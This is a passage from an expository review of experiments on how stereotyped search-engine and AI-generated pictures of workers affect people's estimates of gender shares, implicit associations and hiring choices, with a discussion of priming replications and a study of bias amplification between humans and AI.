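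In the second estimate, the pictures had a weight of about 7 percent and the participants' own earlier answers had a weight of about 80 percent. Replacing eight pictures of men with eight pictures of women raised the average estimate by about 7 percentage points, with a wide margin of error of about 2 to 12 points. According to the fitted equation, someone who first answered 40 percent would answer about 39.5 percent after seeing eight men and 46.5 percent after seeing eight women. In the worked illustration, eight pictures of men, given full weight, would have lowered the estimate to 29 percent, so participants seem to have discounted the pictures heavily or held their earlier beliefs more firmly than the illustration assumes.

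Most gaps between generated pictures and the workforce are smaller than the gap between a set of pictures showing only men and one showing only women. If pictures have a 7 percent weight in a viewer's estimate of women's share of a job, the 38-point gap between SDXL's pictures of scientists and the US workforce would lower that estimate by about 2.7 points. For software developers, the gap of about 18 points would lower it by about 1.3 points. These figures assume that people respond to generated pictures as they did to search results, and they apply only to seeing one small set once.

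Kay and colleagues call the effect small, but suggest it might accumulate over long exposure. Their experiment can't test this, because participants gave their second estimate right after seeing the pictures. The experiment's strength is the two-week gap between the estimates, which made it harder for participants to remember their first answer and adjust the second to please the researchers.

Guilbeault and colleagues ran a larger experiment in March 2022 with a nationally representative sample of 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group searched Google Images for occupations and uploaded a picture of each. A second group searched Google News and uploaded written descriptions. A control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Each participant dealt with 22 occupations from a list of 54 that included astronaut, poet, programmer and social worker. After each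 upload, participants rated which gender they most associated with an occupation, on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

The researchers' main measure was the strength of the association, or how far the rating was from zero in either direction. On average, it was 0.06 higher in the picture group than in either the text group or the control group. The text and control groups differed by only 0.001. Reading about an occupation therefore had almost no effect on the ratings, while looking for pictures made them more gendered.

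In the most striking example, the text group rated "model" −0.32 on average and the picture group rated it −0.62, a difference of 0.30. The average difference across occupations was only 0.06. The scale is two units long, so if participants treated it as a measure of the share of workers who are men or women, 0.06 would amount to 3 percentage points. The uploaded pictures were 0.42 more gendered than the uploaded text, so the ratings differed about a seventh as much as the material did.

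The wording of the question also limits what the result can show, because someone can associate modelling with women more strongly after seeing a picture of a woman without changing their mind about how many models are women. Participants gave each rating right after choosing the picture, so the last face they had seen was fresh in their memory.

Pictures had a stronger effect than text even when both specified a gender. The average strength of association was 0.41 among people who uploaded a gendered picture and 0.35 among those who uploaded a gendered description of the same occupation. This suggests that pictures do more than supply the gender that text often omits. This evidence is weaker than that for the main result because participants chose what to upload, and those who chose gendered descriptions may have differed from the rest.

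After the searches, participants took an Implicit Association Test that measured how readily they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. All the groups showed this association. The picture group's average D score, which measures the strength of the association, was 0.11 higher than the control group's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). It was only 0.05 higher than the text group's, which could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The test provides some evidence that searching for pictures strengthened the association, but little evidence that pictures did so more than text.

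Participants took the test again three days later, and only the picture group still scored significantly higher than the control group. Guilbeault and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting effects, but they call the test results suggestive, partly because the scores varied more between this experiment and an earlier version than the stated ratings did. Also, a significant result for pictures and a non-significant one for text do not prove that pictures and text had different effects. The follow-up measured a general link between men and science, so it does not show whether beliefs about particular occupations lasted three days.

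### Experiments with generated faces

AlDahoul and colleagues tested the effect of AI-generated pictures directly in four preregistered survey experiments. Each participant saw six faces and then estimated a percentage. One experiment concerned the race of workers and another their sex. The other two asked about the appearance of Middle Eastern men and women, including what percentage of the women wear head coverings.

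Some participants saw stereotyped pictures from the standard SDXL model, and others saw more varied pictures from versions the researchers modified. In the experiment on head coverings, all six women in the standard set wore a head covering, compared with three of the six in the varied set. For each question, another 135 people gave a baseline estimate without seeing any pictures.

The varied pictures lowered the estimates on all four questions compared with the baseline. The stereotyped pictures raised them on three and made no significant difference on the fourth. The stereotyped pictures may have had a weaker effect because they matched what people already believed. For example, a viewer who already believes that 95 percent of a profession are men can raise that estimate by at most five points, however many men the pictures show, but can lower it much further.

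The evidence for effects on beliefs about work comes from only two of these experiments, but the head-covering result suggests that the same process applies to other kinds of belief. AlDahoul and colleagues published the work in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, and the abstract's claims about the experiments match those in their 2024 preprint.

The researchers told some participants that the pictures were AI-generated and others that an artist had made them. The label did not significantly change their estimates. This suggests that labelling AI pictures may not stop them from influencing beliefs, but the test was narrow. An artist's picture is also invented, and neither label gives people a reason to think the six faces are a fair sample of a profession. A comparison with real photographs, or with a label saying that the generator draws too many men, would be more informative. The television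 experiment by Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn suggests that a reminder can work if it makes people think about where their examples came from.

A more serious problem is that participants had to name each person's sex or race, or describe features such as skin tone and head covering, before giving their estimate. Someone who has just typed "male" six times has in effect counted the men, and may suspect that the researchers want that count used in the next answer. People who see a picture in a news story don't normally label the faces in it.

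People who saw stereotyped faces and people who saw varied ones went through the same steps, so the difference between those groups must come from the faces. But the questions may have strengthened the effect of the faces. The comparison with the baseline group is less secure, because that group saw no pictures and had no faces to describe. Repeating the experiment without the questions for half the participants would show how much the questions matter.

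All three teams found that pictures shifted people's answers toward what the pictures showed. This agreement is fairly convincing because the teams used different pictures and asked different questions. The shift was small in the two studies based on image search, where its size is easiest to interpret.

### Do the pictures make beliefs less accurate?

Pictures that change someone's estimate of the share of women in a profession may make it more or less accurate, depending on the profession. In the worked illustration, six pictures of men lowered the estimate from 40 to 31 percent. If the profession is surgery, where women are 22 percent of the US workforce, the viewer's error fell from 18 points to 9. If the viewer is thinking of scientists, 48 percent of whom are women, the error rose from 8 points to 17.

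AlDahoul and colleagues describe estimates as less biased when they are lower than those of people who saw no pictures. Whether those lower estimates are also more accurate depends on the true figure. About 64 percent of US physicians are white, so lowering a guess from 75 to 65 percent makes it more accurate, but lowering it from 60 to 50 percent makes it less accurate. Guilbeault and colleagues' measure has a similar limitation, because the strength of an association can rise whether a rating moves towards the real figure or beyond it.

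The effect of pictures also depends on how accurate people's beliefs already were. The psychologist Lee Jussim argues in *Social Perception and Social Reality* (2012) that many common beliefs about groups are fairly accurate, and that psychologists have too often assumed that stereotypes are false. If he is right, people learn about groups largely from the world around them, and a few unrepresentative pictures should have little influence.

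The first answers in Kay and colleagues' experiment support this view, since the real share of women in each job accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in participants' estimates (a correlation of roughly 0.85). The high weight participants gave to their earlier beliefs is also consistent with it. But when people already have a good idea of the real figure, exaggerated pictures will usually make their estimates worse.

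Guesses can also correlate highly with the truth and still be far off. Suppose women hold 20, 50 and 80 percent of the posts in three jobs, and someone guesses 5, 50 and 95 percent. The correlation is perfect because the guesses rise in step with the true figures, yet two of them are wrong by 15 points. Critics of image generators worry about this kind of exaggeration, so evidence that people can rank jobs correctly doesn't settle whether pictures distort their beliefs.

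Other critics doubt that a stereotype is a belief about percentages. Bian and Cimpian (2017), in *Are Stereotypes Accurate?*, point out that people accept general statements such as "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" even though very few mosquitoes carry it. The belief that "surgeons are men" may work the same way, so someone could know what percentage of surgeons are women and still think of them as exceptions.

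Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested whether online media accurately show the relative ages of working women and men. US census data show no systematic age difference between the two groups, but in nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women looked or were younger than men. In the sales industry, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, but Google Images showed the men as older.

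Guilbeault and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment with 459 Americans and found that searching for pictures of occupations strengthened age-related gender bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. This is better evidence that pictures can mislead people, because the belief that women workers are younger than men is false for the workforce as a whole. However, the census does not publish age and sex together for individual occupations, so the researchers could compare pictures with reality only for whole industries. In some occupations the men may really be older.

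### Overestimating progress

Pictures can also mislead people by showing more equality than exists. Many people already overestimate equality. In *Americans Misperceive Racial Economic Equality*, Kraus, Rucker and Richeson (2017) asked participants to compare the economic position of Black and white Americans in the past and present. On average, participants overestimated progress toward equality, mainly because they thought the two groups were more equal today than they are.

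The 2017 edition of *Women in the Workplace*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and LeanIn.Org, found a similar pattern for women at work. Nearly half of men thought women were well represented in leadership at companies where only one in ten senior leaders was a woman. A few visible examples may be enough to give that impression. Neither study tested the effect of pictures, so they show that people overestimate equality, but not that balanced pictures would cause this.

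If all-male pictures can lower people's estimates of how many women do a job, pictures with many women should be able to raise them. In AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, varied sets of pictures changed beliefs at least as reliably as stereotyped ones. Kay and colleagues suggest that balanced search results could, over time, give people a less stereotyped view of professions. For a job that few women do, however, raising people's estimates of how many women currently do it would make those estimates less accurate.

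The weight of 7 percent gives a rough idea of the size of each error, compared with pictures that match the workforce. For software developers, a set with equal numbers of men and women would raise a viewer's estimate of women's share by about 2.1 points, while SDXL's nearly all-male set would lower it by 1.3, so the balanced set would mislead people slightly more. For scientists, SDXL's pictures would mislead people more, lowering the estimate by 2.7 points, while the balanced set would raise it by only 0.1.

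Overestimating equality in a profession can have different consequences from underestimating it by the same amount. People who think a profession is already equal may see less reason to support measures against discrimination, which is why Kraus, Rucker and Richeson expect the misperception to affect policy. In their study, white participants gave more accurate estimates after the researchers asked them to think about how discrimination persists. Publishers could similarly add the real share of women to the caption of a picture showing equal numbers of men and women, so that readers see women doing the job without concluding that half the workforce is female.

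## How pictures activate stereotypes and change automatic associations

Someone who knows what share of surgeons are women, and who thinks women are just as good at surgery, may still automatically associate surgery with men. Stereotyped pictures might bring this association to mind for a few moments, or they might strengthen it, so that it comes to mind more easily for months or years. A passing thought matters mainly if the viewer is about to make a decision, such as whom to interview. A stronger association would matter in more situations, but it is harder to demonstrate.

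### How a cue brings a stereotype to mind

Psychologists often describe stereotyping in three steps. *What Does It Take to Activate Stereotypes?* (Müller and Rothermund, 2014) outlines these steps and tests one of them. People first place a person in a social group, then traits they associate with that group come to mind, and finally those traits influence how they judge or treat the person. For example, a viewer might notice that the physicist in an AI-generated picture is a man, and ideas linked with men and physics, such as brilliance, then come to mind more easily. If the viewer next reads a job application, those ideas may affect how they judge the applicant unless they set them aside.

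The second step resembles semantic priming, a well-established effect. People recognise the word "doctor" faster after reading "nurse" than after reading "cat", an example from *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024). The usual explanation is that memory links related ideas, so activating one partly activates the others.

People can override an automatic association, but they need time. *Stereotypes and Prejudice* (Devine, 1989) describes an experiment in which the psychologist James Neely told participants to expect a bird's name after the word "body". When the next word appeared within a quarter of a second, "body" still made them faster at recognising body parts, such as "arm". When it appeared after two seconds, they were faster at recognising the bird names they expected.

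### Knowing a stereotype without believing it

Devine used this difference between automatic and deliberate responses to explain how stereotypes can still affect unprejudiced people. In the first of three studies, 40 white American students described the cultural stereotype of Black people in lists, whether or not they believed it. The more prejudiced and less prejudiced students listed much the same things, and two judges who read the lists could not reliably tell which group had written them.

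In the third study, 67 white students anonymously listed their own thoughts about Black Americans. Sixty percent of the more prejudiced students mentioned hostility or violence, compared with 9 percent of the others. Devine concluded that both groups know the stereotype, but less prejudiced people reject it and deliberately replace it with their own beliefs.

The second study tested whether the stereotype could influence people who had no chance to suppress it. Devine flashed words at the edge of 78 white students' vision, too briefly to read. For some students, 20 percent of the words related to the stereotype of Black people, and for others, 80 percent did. None of the words directly mentioned hostility. The students then read about Donald, a man of unspecified race who does ambiguous things such as refusing to pay rent until someone repaints his apartment. Students in the 80 percent group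 rated Donald's hostility at 7.52 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.87 in the 20 percent group. The effect did not differ significantly between more and less prejudiced students.

If this account is right, a stereotyped picture could influence viewers who sincerely reject the stereotype, especially when they are busy or distracted. But the second study is weak support for it. A sample of 78 is too small to show that activation was equally strong in both groups, and the effect was slightly reversed among less prejudiced students who saw one of the two word lists. Locke, MacLeod and Walker (1994), in *Automatic and controlled activation of stereotypes*, criticised Devine's experimental evidence on several grounds. The Donald story came from an older experiment that used a different task to bring hostility to mind, and large replications of that experiment have since found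 effects close to zero. Even without the Donald result, the other two studies support the distinction between knowing a stereotype and believing it.

### Does activation happen every time?

Later evidence suggests that stereotypes come to mind less automatically than Devine proposed. Müller and Rothermund showed 294 people in Germany a word with male or female associations for a fifth of a second, followed by a first name. When participants had to sort the names as male or female, they took 551 milliseconds on average if the word and name matched and 564 if they didn't.

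That difference of 13 milliseconds may have little to do with stereotypes. A word that people associate with women could prepare them to press the "female" key. To test this, the same participants also sorted names of people from names of towns, a task in which gender was irrelevant. In that task, matching words made no significant difference to response times. The sample was large enough to give a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as the one in the earlier study being repeated. Even in that earlier study, the effect had appeared only for words that specify a sex by definition, such as "mother", not for job titles such as "secretary" and "doctor".

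A picture of a worker may activate a stereotype more readily than a single word does. Müller and Rothermund point to other experiments in which stereotypes did come to mind when participants saw a person's group membership together with a context. A picture of a woman at a hospital bedside provides both. But the result from the towns task suggests that activation also depends on the viewer's purpose. Someone choosing a picture for its colours may think less about gender than someone choosing a picture to represent "our engineers".

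### What the priming replications call into question

Some psychologists have made much bolder claims about what a passing cue can do. In one well-known experiment, people primed with the idea of a professor did better on a trivia quiz than people primed with the idea of football hooligans. In another, words related to old age seemed to make people walk more slowly. Psychologists call this social priming. Semantic priming affects only how easily an idea comes to mind, but social priming is supposed to change attitudes or behaviour too.

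These findings have replicated poorly. Mac Giolla and colleagues collected 70 close replications of 49 social priming findings, and only 17 percent produced a significant effect in the original direction. Of the 18 replications whose teams included an original author, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did. The average effect in the independent replications was almost exactly zero (d = 0.002, 95 percent confidence interval −0.03 to 0.03).

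This record makes it implausible that briefly seeing a generated picture of a male engineer would noticeably change how someone behaves in an unrelated task several minutes later. It is much less informative about whether the picture makes the idea of a male engineer easier to retrieve, because Mac Giolla and colleagues deliberately left out studies that measured only that kind of effect. Discover Magazine's *Social Priming* argues that effects lasting a fraction of a second are more plausible than effects lasting several minutes.

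The failed replications also don't refute the experiments on beliefs described earlier, in which people looked openly at pictures of workers and then answered questions about the same jobs. They aren't evidence about the effects of exposure over many years either.

### An experiment with a simulated image generator

Sim and colleagues tested whether generated pictures change an automatic association between men and brilliance. Across three online experiments, 1,933 American adults finished the study, and the researchers analysed data from 1,881 of them after excluding those who, for example, skipped tasks or answered carelessly.

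Most participants believed they were evaluating a new image generator. They chose prompts from a menu, and each prompt brought up four pictures already made with Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers asked them to judge how many of the four looked like real photographs. Twelve prompts named jobs, six stereotypically male, such as physicist and engineer, and six stereotypically female, such as nurse and librarian. Six more prompts named things such as books, a bird or a DVD. Participants who saw workers viewed 48 pictures of them and 24 other pictures.

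The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that saw different mixtures of men and women. One group saw only the stereotypical sex in each job, and another saw that sex in at least three of every four pictures, which is closer to what the model normally produces. A balanced group saw two women and two men in each job. In the reversed group, all the physicists were women and all the nurses were men. A comparison group saw only the pictures without workers, and in the second experiment another group did not use the generator.

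Participants then took the Implicit Association Test on gender and brilliance described earlier. The table shows each group's average D score. A higher score means a stronger link between men and brilliance.

| Pictures seen before the test | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workers | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| Workers all stereotypical | 0.18 | – | – |
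| At least three in four stereotypical | 0.15 | – | – |
| Women and men equally often | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Workers all reversed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

### Stereotyped pictures did not raise the scores

The two groups that saw stereotyped pictures scored slightly lower than the group that saw no workers, but neither difference was statistically significant. The scores also did not show that more stereotyped pictures steadily produced more bias, because people who saw balanced pictures had the highest average score in the first experiment.

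The result does not rule out a very small increase. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a decrease of d = 0.27 to an increase of 0.16 for the fully stereotyped pictures, and from a decrease of 0.34 to an increase of 0.09 for the mostly stereotyped ones. Both upper limits are below 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect.

Sim and colleagues planned for about 176 people per group, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect size (d) of 0.30. The same chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 would require nearly 1,600 people per group. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a moderate immediate effect on this association, but not against a very small one.

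Sim and colleagues suggest that the pictures made no difference because people already strongly associated brilliance with men, so brief exposure to more of the same added little. This is plausible, but the scores had room to rise. The comparison group averaged 0.20, which is only a slight association by the test's usual convention. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 28 percent of that group scored below zero, meaning they linked brilliance with women more readily than with men.

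The association may instead have changed little because stereotyped pictures rarely surprise anyone. A standard model of learning, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, says that people and animals learn in proportion to how far an event differs from what they expected:

change in association = learning rate × (what appeared − what was expected)

If a viewer expects 85 percent of physicists to be men, a stereotyped set of pictures, showing only men, exceeds that expectation by 15 points, while a reversed set, showing only women, falls 85 points short. The reversed set should therefore have nearly six times as much effect. If it lowered the score by d = 0.29, as it did in the first experiment, the stereotyped set would raise the score by only about 0.05 and a balanced set would lower it by about 0.12. The results for the stereotyped and balanced sets are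 compatible with these predictions but too imprecise to confirm them.

The exposure may also have been too short or too superficial. Participants saw the pictures for a few minutes and paid attention to whether they looked real, so they had no particular reason to think about gender. In Guilbeault and colleagues' image-search experiment, people chose pictures to represent each job and then rated the job's gender, and their scores on an Implicit Association Test did rise.

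The choice of test could also matter. The pictures showed men and women in jobs, while the test concerned brilliance and friendliness, so it could detect an effect only if seeing a male physicist, for example, led people to associate men in general with genius. A test that asked people to pair men and women with "engineer" and "nurse" would be closer to what the pictures showed. The reversed pictures did lower scores in the first experiment, which suggests the test can detect some effects of pictures, but that result has been difficult to repeat.

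### Reversed pictures had an inconsistent effect

In the first experiment, people who saw reversed pictures scored lower than those who saw no workers (d = 0.29, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.50). In the second, the reversed group scored lower than people who had skipped the generator (d = 0.21), but the difference was barely significant, with a confidence interval starting at 0.001. The reversed group did not differ significantly from people who had used the generator without seeing workers (d = 0.13). In the third experiment, the reversed group scored slightly higher than the comparison group, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

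Across the three comparisons with people who used the generator but saw no workers, the average decrease, weighted by sample size, was about d = 0.11, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 0.23. Reversed pictures may therefore reduce the association a little, but the first experiment probably overstated the effect.

Sim and colleagues ran the third experiment in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, and suggest that news about diversity policies and AI may have left people tired of such messages. They did not test this explanation, and chance explains the result at least as well, because the second experiment had already produced a smaller effect than the first.

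The researchers also looked for people on whom reversed pictures worked better, but the patterns changed between experiments.

- People who used image generators more often had lower scores after seeing balanced or reversed pictures in the first experiment. In the second, frequency of use did not significantly change the effect of the pictures.
- Older people seemed to respond more to reversed pictures in the second experiment but not in the first.
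- Women who saw reversed pictures in the second experiment scored lower than women who saw no workers (d = 0.32), while men showed almost no difference. But the gap between women's and men's responses was not itself statistically significant, and the first experiment found no significant gap either.

With this many comparisons, such patterns are reasonable to test in new experiments, but they are not a sound basis for choosing which users should see reversed pictures.

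### Stated beliefs and frequent users

In the first experiment, the pictures had no significant effect on participants' stated beliefs. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that a genius-level IQ is more common among men. They also said whether they associated genius and friendliness more with men or women.

More frequent users of image generators reported more sexist beliefs. In the second experiment, frequency of use had a correlation of 0.19 with believing that men are more brilliant than women, and of 0.21 with hostile sexism, meaning openly antagonistic views of women. At 0.21, frequency of use accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in people's answers. Use was also weakly related to benevolent sexism, which treats women as needing men's protection. The relationships were similar in the first experiment.

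Sim and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation, though they say it may reflect a long-term effect that a brief experiment cannot detect. People with more sexist beliefs may be more interested in image generators, or something else may explain both. Men in the first experiment expressed more of these beliefs than women did, so if men also use generators more, that alone could produce some of the correlation. Researchers could test for a long-term effect by randomly assigning people to use different versions of a generator for several months and measuring their beliefs before and after.

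### Do changes in automatic associations last?

In 2001, Nilanjana Dasgupta and Anthony Greenwald ran an experiment that also used pictures. After seeing pictures of admired Black people and disliked white people, participants showed a weaker automatic preference for white people over Black people, both immediately and a day later. Their stated attitudes didn't change. The results challenged psychologists' earlier expectation that automatic associations would be very hard to change.

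The effect was much smaller when other researchers tried to repeat it. In 2010, Jennifer Joy-Gaba and Brian Nosek reported four studies with a total of 4,628 participants. Seeing admired Black people reduced the automatic preference by an average of d = 0.08, about a tenth of the original effect.

In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested whether such changes last. They gave 6,321 people one of nine brief interventions or a control task. All nine interventions immediately reduced automatic racial preference, but none had an effect several hours to several days later. The immediate reduction therefore seems to reflect what people had just been thinking about, rather than a lasting change in what they associate with each group.

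Sim and colleagues' main results come from a test that participants took right after seeing the pictures. The reversed group may have scored lower only because examples of women physicists were fresh in their minds. The same caution would have applied if stereotyped pictures had raised the scores.

People's surroundings may still matter even though the effects of short interventions fade. Heidi Vuletich and Keith Payne reanalysed Lai and colleagues' data in 2019 and found that individuals' scores mostly varied randomly between tests, while each university's average returned to its earlier level. Universities with more signs of structural inequality also had higher average bias. Vuletich and Payne argue that automatic bias reflects people's environment more than a fixed personal trait.

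On this view, looking at pictures for a few minutes would have little effect, whether they matched stereotypes or reversed them, because people soon return to their usual surroundings. Generated pictures could still matter if they became common enough to change those surroundings, but this is only an extrapolation. The reanalysis did not concern pictures of workers, and data from a small number of universities cannot show what caused the differences between them. Some of the random movement in individual scores could also be noise in the test.

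### Do changed associations change behaviour?

*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. On a scale almost identical to Cohen's d, procedures that directly strengthened an association raised scores on tests of automatic bias by an average of 0.21, and those that directly weakened one lowered scores by 0.23. Strengthening associations was therefore about as easy as weakening them, which is some evidence against the idea that Sim and colleagues' stereotyped pictures had no effect because automatic bias is hard to increase. However, the studies covered many topics, including some where people may have started with weaker associations.

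The true effects may be smaller still. Fewer studies than expected had non-significant results on these tests, which suggests that researchers or journals left some unpublished. Only 3 percent of the samples received an intervention lasting more than one session, and fewer than 7 percent had follow-up measurements. Most samples consisted entirely of university students. We can therefore learn little from this research about adults who see similar pictures for years.

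Most important for the argument about image generators, procedures that directly weakened associations changed behaviour by an average of only 0.10. Forscher and colleagues also found no evidence that changes in automatic associations caused the changes in behaviour. However, they could test this on only 63 samples, and errors in measuring associations and behaviour may have hidden a real link.

A change in an association test score is therefore poor evidence that someone will treat people differently. Even if stereotyped pictures did raise these scores, recruiters who saw them might not turn away more women. Sim and colleagues found no increase in their experiment, but pictures might still influence hiring decisions through recruiters' conscious beliefs about who usually does the job. Testing whether pictures affect hiring requires experiments that measure hiring decisions.

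## How pictures affect judgements of job candidates

A recruiter cannot know in advance how well an applicant would do the job. *Sure you are ready?*, a paper on academic recruitment, says that evaluators often use a shortcut and judge applicants by how much they resemble people who have typically succeeded in the job. Psychologists call a mental image of the typical member of a category a prototype. AI-generated pictures could affect hiring by changing a recruiter's prototype of an occupation. If nearly every picture of an engineer shows a man, a woman who applies may seem a less obvious choice, even to a recruiter who has nothing against women engineers.

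### Judging candidates by their fit

The psychologist Madeline Heilman set out the best-known account of this process, the lack-of-fit model, in 1983. Evaluators compare their idea of what a job requires with their idea of the candidate, and expect the candidate to do badly if the two don't match. Stereotypes can distort both ideas. Heilman, Caleo and Manzi (2024), in *Women at Work*, explain that people tend to see women as communal (warm and considerate) but not as agentic (assertive and driven). Many male-dominated jobs seem to require agentic people, so evaluators may expect a woman to be less competent before they know anything else about her.

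*Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders* (Eagly and Karau, 2002) distinguishes two forms of prejudice. People see women as less promising candidates for leadership than men. They also judge the same leadership behaviour less favourably when a woman does it, because it conflicts with their view of how women should behave.

The problem can also affect men. In *The Influence of Sexual Orientation on the Perceived Fit of Male Applicants*, Clarke and Arnold (2018) asked 128 adults with recruitment experience to rate male applicants. Participants rated a heterosexual man as less effective and less hirable when the job was associated with women. Pictures that show only female nurses could therefore put male applicants at a disadvantage.

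Pictures might change viewers' prototype of a worker in two ways. In the simpler case, viewers learn what sex the typical worker is and prefer candidates of that sex. Pictures might also change what the job seems to require. A picture of a stern man at the head of a table suggests that executives need to be forceful, and an evaluator might then mark down a gentle candidate of either sex. The experiments on pictures have mostly tested the simpler case.

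More pictures of women in a job would also do little about the second form of prejudice in Eagly and Karau's theory, because a woman can match the prototype of a manager and still annoy people who think women shouldn't give orders. Appearing to fit a job better doesn't always help women either. *Emphasizing the Communal Demands of a Leader Role* reports that describing a leadership job in more communal terms made interviews less stressful for women but did not make the women more successful.

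### Pictures of jobs that people don't know

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) directly tested whether pictures change the prototype and then the choice of candidate in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*. They first searched Google Images for the word "person", in the local language, through servers in 37 countries and later in 52. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with more gender inequality (the correlation was 0.47 in the first set of countries and 0.50 in the second). About 90 percent of the people pictured were men in Hungary and Turkey, compared with about half in Iceland and Finland.

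The researchers then used these proportions in three preregistered experiments with 395 people. They chose four trades that few participants would know: chandler (a candle maker or ship's supplier), draper (a cloth seller), peruker (a wig maker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). For each trade, they used real pictures to make a mock page of Google results. The proportions came from searches for "person", so the pages do not show what Google would have returned for a peruker in Turkey or Iceland.

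In the first experiment, 130 Americans said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a page of pictures, and answered again. For some jobs, 90 percent of the people pictured were men, and for others, half were. Participants then said what type of person was most likely to be hired. Finally, they saw photographs of a man and a woman who had supposedly applied, and chose one.

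Before seeing any pictures, most participants imagined a man in each trade. The balanced pictures raised the share who imagined a woman by 19 percentage points, to 58 percent. After the mostly male pictures, the share was 31 percent, not significantly different from before. The published test statistics imply that participants chose the female applicant about 64 percent of the time after balanced pictures and about 39 percent of the time after mostly male ones.

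A gap of 25 points is large for a single look at a page of pictures. The researchers randomly assigned the pictures to trades, so the pictures must have caused the gap. But participants made their hiring choices only after seeing pictures, so the experiment cannot show whether mostly male pictures made them less likely to choose a woman than if they had seen no pictures.

The response to the balanced pictures is also larger than prototype learning would predict. Someone who starts out thinking that a peruker is probably a man, and then sees equal numbers of men and women, should choose the woman about half the time at most. Participants chose the woman nearly two-thirds of the time, possibly because each person saw both kinds of page, and a balanced page may have seemed full of women compared with one showing 90 percent men. Participants may also have guessed the purpose of the study, since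 they answered the same question about men and women before and after seeing the pictures.

In the second experiment, 137 people saw pages with either 90 percent men or 70 percent women. The mostly female pages matched the results for "person" in Belgium. This time, the mostly male pictures strengthened the male prototype by about 11 points. The mostly female pictures shifted it towards women by about 32 points, perhaps because they contradicted what people had assumed. A third experiment, with 128 people, used the same pages and also asked participants to choose between two applicants. They chose the woman about 33 points more often after seeing the mostly female pictures than after seeing the mostly male ones.

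Vlasceanu and Amodio also estimated that about two-thirds of the effect on hiring in the first experiment came through the gender participants imagined the worker to be (95 percent confidence interval, 47 to 92 percent). This fits the theory, but the researchers measured what participants imagined and did not control it separately. A participant who has just said that a peruker is probably a woman may pick the woman simply to be consistent.

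### Generated pictures of financial managers

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) used a familiar job and pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, rather than the obscure jobs and search engine pictures used in the peruker experiments. Their several experiments had 1,401 participants in total, 100 of whom took part in the main experiment on generated pictures.

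The researchers asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 100 headshots of a financial manager. Thirty people labelled the images. By majority vote, 85 percent showed white men, 11 percent white women, 3 percent men of other races and 1 percent women of other races. In the United States, only 44.3 percent of financial managers are men of any race.

Participants first completed 100 rounds of a choice task. In each round, they saw photographs of six real people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and clicked on the person they thought was most likely to be a financial manager. The researchers had balanced the photographs for age and attractiveness. Half of the participants then completed 100 rounds in which they saw three AI-generated pictures of financial managers for 1.5 seconds. They knew that AI had made the pictures. The other half, the control group, saw fractals, which are abstract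 repeating patterns. Everyone then repeated the choice task.

| Person chosen | Before generated pictures | After generated pictures | Before fractals | After fractals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 27.3% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% | 12.0% | 11.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% | 20.5% | 19.7% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
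| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% | 14.6% | 17.1% |

Choosing at random would have meant picking each demographic group about 17 percent of the time. Participants chose white men nearly twice that often before seeing the generated pictures, and the pictures raised this by 5.8 percentage points. The control group chose white men slightly less often the second time. The difference between the two changes was about 7 points (d = 0.46), but with only 50 people in each experimental group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1 to 13 points. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task produced the same pattern.

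The share for Asian women fell by 3.1 points, which accounts for more than half of the increase for white men. The share for white women barely changed, although white men outnumbered them almost eight to one in the pictures. Participants may have learned to think of financial managers as white as well as male, which a study of sex alone would not have shown.

The effect was modest relative to the skew in the pictures. White men's share of the choices started about 53 points below their share of the pictures, and this gap shrank by about a ninth. That is roughly comparable to the 7 percent weight that people gave to search results in Kay and colleagues' experiment. Participants in the newer experiment saw far more pictures, 300 in a few minutes, but saw each one only briefly.

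Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts. They argue that even a temporary change could matter because so many people see AI-generated content. A temporary change would matter for recruiters only if they saw such pictures shortly before making decisions.

### How people learn an AI system's bias

Glickman and Sharot tested the feedback loop that their paper's title refers to in a separate experiment on judging emotions. Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

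The researchers trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers. It then labelled 65 percent of new sets as more sad, turning a 3-point bias into a 15-point one. To find out why, they trained the program on other answers with the same 3-point bias. It reproduced the bias when the answers were otherwise correct, but labelled every set as more sad when they were otherwise random. A program that can't find a reliable pattern makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer, so training it on inconsistent human answers can amplify a slight bias.

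In the last stage, another 50 people judged each set, saw the program's answer and could then change their own. When the program disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers, given before they saw the program's, also became more biased. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51 percent in the first block of trials to 61 percent in the last.

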